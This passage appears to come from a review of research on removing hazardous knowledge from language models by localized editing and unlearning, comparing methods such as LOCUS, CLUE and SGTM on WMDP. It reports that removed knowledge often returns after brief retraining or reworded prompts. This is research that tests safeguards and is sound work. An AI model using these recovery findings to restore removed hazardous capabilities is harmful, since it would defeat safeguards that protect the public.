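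The result on WMDP was much weaker. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the heads for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity overlapped, and no search method found a set that lowered the scores by much. In the 3-billion and 1-billion versions, switching off a single head lowered the WMDP score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. But the score on MMLU, a broad exam in the same format, fell to the same level. Bair and colleagues conclude that this head helps the small models answer multiple-choice knowledge questions of any kind.

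A low WMDP score is little evidence that an edit removed hazardous knowledge unless the model still does well on other multiple-choice exams. An edit can bring the score down to chance by breaking the model's ability to pick an option, while leaving the hazardous knowledge intact.

Even the clear result for mathematics covers only part of what removing a capability requires. Bair and colleagues found that the top heads are necessary but not sufficient. A model reduced to little more than those heads performs poorly, so the rest of the skill is elsewhere in the network. They aimed to locate skills rather than remove them permanently, so how quickly retraining would restore the mathematics is a separate question.

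### Editing where the model looks a fact up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, an early reply to Hase and colleagues, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued that causal tracing finds the wrong components because it judges each one by its effect on the final answer. This favours the components that extract an answer and put it into words over the earlier MLP layers that supply the knowledge. If an editor changes only the extraction, the knowledge remains, and the model may still reach it by another route.

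They tested this on 1,567 athletes and their sports in three text models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found the lookup layers by training simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, then picking the layers where accuracy rose steeply. They then trained the models to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes, fine-tuning either those layers, an equal number of weights chosen by causal tracing, or the whole model.

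An edit at any of these sites can look successful when tested with the original prompt, so harder tests are more useful. When the same question was asked in multiple-choice form, only the edits to lookup layers still worked to a meaningful degree. Guo and colleagues also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at sites chosen by tracing regained up to 63% of the forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. After the edits at traced sites, the classifiers could still read the old sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

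This is good evidence that the edit site can affect how robust an edit is, even where it hardly affects immediate success. But the relearning result comes from only one task. On CounterFact, a general set of facts, none of the edited models relearned much, so the results did not distinguish between the sites.

Location mattered least in the task most like removing a capability. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or American football player at once, edits at most sites worked about equally well, though edits to the lookup layers did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. Models easily relearned the original sports after all of these edits. This is unsurprising, because a model that sees a few basketball players restored to basketball can guess the rest. Edits that remove knowledge of a hazardous field may have the same weakness, because the field's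 facts support one another.

### Planting knowledge in known weights

Nobody knows where a normally trained model stores a fact, so a localization method's answer can't be checked against the true location. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models in which the location was known. They trained OLMo language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They chose three groups to be forgotten and three to be kept.

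After unlearning, they scored each weight by how much it had changed, or by how far the change reversed the original training. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the "forget" groups scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so random scoring would give 0.5. For each method, they reported whichever scoring gave the best result.

The study tested AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT; MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose modules; and SimNPO, which trains without choosing a location. SimNPO had the highest precision for email addresses in the smaller model, at 0.515. An "oracle" method that was given the correct weights and used a very simple unlearning rule scored 0.915.

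The result for current methods is clear, but the test is strict. The planted weights are scattered at random through the network, and normal training may well store knowledge differently. AlphaEdit can change only certain matrices, so it could never have matched the whole pattern. To account for this limit, Boglioni and colleagues measured precision only within the parts each method can edit, but the scores did not improve.

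SimNPO suppressed the email addresses almost as well as the oracle but reduced general ability slightly more. After further training on other personal data, the oracle's model recovered fewer of the forgotten addresses than any other. For the numerical details, SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant to such recovery. Boglioni and colleagues show that targeting the right weights can make forgetting last longer, but that a method can sometimes do just as well without targeting them.

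In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) also planted facts in known places. Their localization score identified where the facts were stored almost perfectly (AUROC 0.981), but the storage location was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Editing through low-rank adapters (LoRA) worked better for 35 of the 36, apparently regardless of where the fact was stored.

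They therefore choose weights by the predicted effect of the update. For a group of weights $g$, the score is

$$s(g) = \frac{e_F - \max(e_R,\, e_P,\, 0)}{|e_N| + \epsilon}$$

where $e_F$ is the predicted forgetting, $e_R$ and $e_P$ are the predicted damage to retained and specially protected behaviour, $e_N$ is the change in neutral behaviour, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A group scores well if updating it would cause a lot of forgetting and little else. On LACUNA's models, this score, combined with an optional revision of the choice late in training, beat the selected rival methods in all six comparisons under two unlearning objectives. Under a third objective, several simpler choices stayed ahead.

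The score does not take into account where the knowledge is. If the results of Qian and colleagues hold for hazardous knowledge, an editor could work without localization in the strict sense, but would still need a good estimate of which harmless abilities an update would damage.

### Two attempts on hazardous knowledge

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate neurons that serve only hazardous answers from neurons that harmless tasks also need. It extracts one circuit, a reduced network that reproduces the behaviour, for the WMDP questions and another for a harmless task. It then writes both circuits as logical formulas and uses a solver to find which neurons to change so that the first circuit fails and the second still works. Neurons for which the solver finds no consistent answer are called "conflict neurons". CLUE trains the purely hazardous neurons to forget, and the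 conflict neurons to forget and retain at the same time.

When sentiment classification was the harmless task, 44% of neurons were in conflict and only 4% belonged to the cybersecurity questions alone. Either judging the tone of a film review uses many of the same abilities as answering questions about cyberattacks, or the circuits include a lot of general language processing. The second explanation seems more likely, and it would mean that CLUE had not isolated the hazardous knowledge.

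Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, present a more selective method called LOCUS. It works in three stages:

1. It pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps their internal activations, one module at a time. A module counts as important if the harmless activation weakens the hazardous answer, or if the hazardous activation strengthens it in the other prompt.
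2. In the important modules, it finds the directions in which hazardous and harmless inputs differ most, and removes from these whatever overlaps with general abilities.
3. It trains about 1% of the weights in these modules to forget what is left, leaving out the parts of each update that would harm general abilities.

The change to a weight matrix in the second stage is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W\,(I - \lambda\,QQ^\top)$$

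where the columns of $Q$ are the directions to remove. With $\lambda = 1$, the new matrix ignores whatever part of its input lies along those directions. That suits a whole field of knowledge better than ROME's edit to a single key.

The next table shows both methods' results on WMDP. Chen and colleagues ran CLUE with four different harmless tasks, so its results are ranges. The last column gives general ability as a share of the original model's, but the two studies measured it with different tests.

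| Method and model | Field | WMDP accuracy before (%) | WMDP accuracy after (%) | General ability kept (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLUE, Zephyr-7B | Cybersecurity | 55.5 | 25.6–30.3 | 62–73 |
| CLUE, Zephyr-7B | Biology | 64.5 | 28.7–41.4 | 73–80 |
| LOCUS, Qwen3-8B | Cybersecurity | 61.7 | 39.9 | 96 |
| LOCUS, Qwen3-8B | Biology | 64.8 | 37.8 | 96 |
| LOCUS, Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 59.9 | 38.9 | 96 |

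CLUE brought the cybersecurity score close to guessing, but it damaged the model's general ability so much that it defeated the purpose. After the cybersecurity edits, the general score, an average of seven benchmarks that are mostly multiple-choice, fell from 0.62 to between 0.39 and 0.46. Guessing would score roughly 0.3 to 0.35, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on ordinary questions too. Some of the apparent forgetting may be the loss of multiple-choice answering that Bair's group warns about. The edits were also hardly local, since CLUE changed 58% of the parameters.

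Chen and colleagues report much better retention on the harmless tasks, such as a rise from 73% to 99% on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. But CLUE trains on those tasks, so the rise comes from new learning and doesn't show that the edit spared old abilities. CLUE did preserve more general ability than the seven other methods in nearly every setting.

After LOCUS edits, Qwen3 can still answer multiple-choice questions, a check that CLUE fails. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 64.9%. Removing biology lowered its cybersecurity and chemistry scores by less than one point each. Das and Roy also edited equally large random sets of modules, a control that most studies of erasure in VLMs have lacked. Editing the located modules lowered scores much more than editing random ones when the number of modules was small or moderate, but the difference shrank as the number grew. This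 fits the results from single attention heads and image classifiers, where location mattered most for very small edits.

The biology score of 37.8% is still above the 25% expected from guessing, and about a third of the original advantage over guessing remains. The general ability results also don't include a separate score for harmless biology, where one would expect the most damage.

LOCUS takes about 33 minutes on one GPU for Qwen3-8B. Das and Roy compare this with 18.5 hours for retraining all the parameters, but training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch takes far longer than that, so the time saved over starting again with filtered data would be much larger.

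The result on relearning is less encouraging. Das and Roy trained the edited models further on 100 biology questions kept separate from the test:

| Model and method | Original (%) | After removal (%) | After further training (%) | Share of the drop regained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, LOCUS | 64.8 | 37.8 | 58.4 | 76 |
| Gemma-3-4B, LOCUS | 60.9 | 39.0 | 55.2 | 74 |
| Phi-4-mini, LOCUS | 58.6 | 39.8 | 53.8 | 74 |
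| Qwen3-8B, whole model trained to forget | 64.8 | 38.9 | 64.5 | 99 |

LOCUS slowed recovery, especially early in training. But training on just a hundred questions restored three quarters of the lost score. That is too few to teach a model a whole field, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. Das and Roy acknowledge this and describe the result as increased resistance, not irreversible deletion.

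### Deciding the location before training

All these methods search for knowledge after training has spread it through the model. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead choose its location before training. Their method, SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking), reserves a small part of every layer for the knowledge to be removed. In their main experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer.

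Training on articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained the whole network as usual on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

SGTM helps most with hazardous text that nobody has labelled. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents but is right about only 44% of those it flags, so filtering with it discards a lot of harmless text. With SGTM, unlabelled examples of the target subject also tend to update the reserved weights, because those weights already handle the subject.

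They measured this leakage in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target for deletion. The model saw 144 million words and word pieces of unlabelled Spanish. After deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 words and word pieces, less than 1% of that amount. The leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

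The Wikipedia model's durability was tested by retraining it on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. The comparison was RMU, an unlearning method for models that have already been trained.

| How the biology was removed | Retraining steps needed |
| --- | --- |
| RMU, after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
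| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

By this measure, deleting the reserved weights worked as well as never showing the model the text. SGTM also kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strict filter did. Part of SGTM's resistance to retraining may come from the model being slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of equal general ability, its retraining curve eventually merged with that of the less strict filter. SGTM still resisted retraining far more than RMU did.

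SGTM needs about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability, and it can't help with existing models. The developer also has to decide what counts as hazardous before training begins. One advantage is that a single training run produces two models, one with the hazardous knowledge for vetted users and one without it for everyone else.

The models are tiny by current standards, too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues instead measured how well the models predict biology text. Wikipedia biology is also a whole subject, and separating the dangerous part of biology from the rest would be harder because the two share most of their vocabulary and background.

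### What would count as proof in a vision-language model

None of these eight studies tested a VLM or hazardous knowledge that depends on recognising something in a picture. The closest work comes from Balaji and colleagues and from Yao and colleagues, who trained VLMs to stop giving unsafe answers about images. They measured only the models' answers, so their results don't show whether the models kept the dangerous capability.

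Knowledge can survive removal in more ways in a VLM than in a text-only model. After an answer about an image is deleted, the model often gives it again when the question is reworded or the picture is changed. Unlearning with text carries over only partly to images, and vice versa. SGTM would need reserved weights and labelled examples for both kinds of input.

A convincing demonstration could begin with a harmless stand-in, such as diagnosing plant diseases from photographs and recommending treatment. Researchers would train two copies of a small VLM, one with all the material on plant diseases and one without it. They would then edit the first copy and compare it with the second. Five results together would make a strong case:

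- The edited model does no better than the untrained copy on open-ended tasks and multiple-choice questions, whether the input is a photograph, a name or both. It should not score far below guessing either, which would be a sign of suppression.
- It keeps its closely related harmless abilities, such as identifying healthy plants and answering general questions about botany. An average over broad benchmarks would hide damage to these.
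- Relearning takes as long as learning for the first time.
- The chosen weights beat random sets of the same size, and also beat unlearning applied to the whole model.
- Testers who did not develop the method, and who know how it works, fail to recover the ability within a budget agreed in advance.

The relearning result can be expressed as a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{training needed by the edited model}}{\text{training needed by a model that never had the ability}}$$

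A value near 1 would mean that the edit left the model no head start in relearning. With the strictly filtered Wikipedia model as the reference, SGTM scores 350/350, or 1, and RMU scores 50/350, or about 0.14. Das and Roy had no such reference model for LOCUS, but its quick recovery from 100 questions suggests a value well below 1.

Success with plant diseases would not show that editing works on a real hazard, which may overlap more with useful knowledge. Qualified testers would have to repeat the experiment on the real capability under restricted access, with realistic tasks as well as WMDP questions. A model that passed could still use information from the user's prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share this weakness with data filtering, and propose knowledge removal as one safeguard among several.
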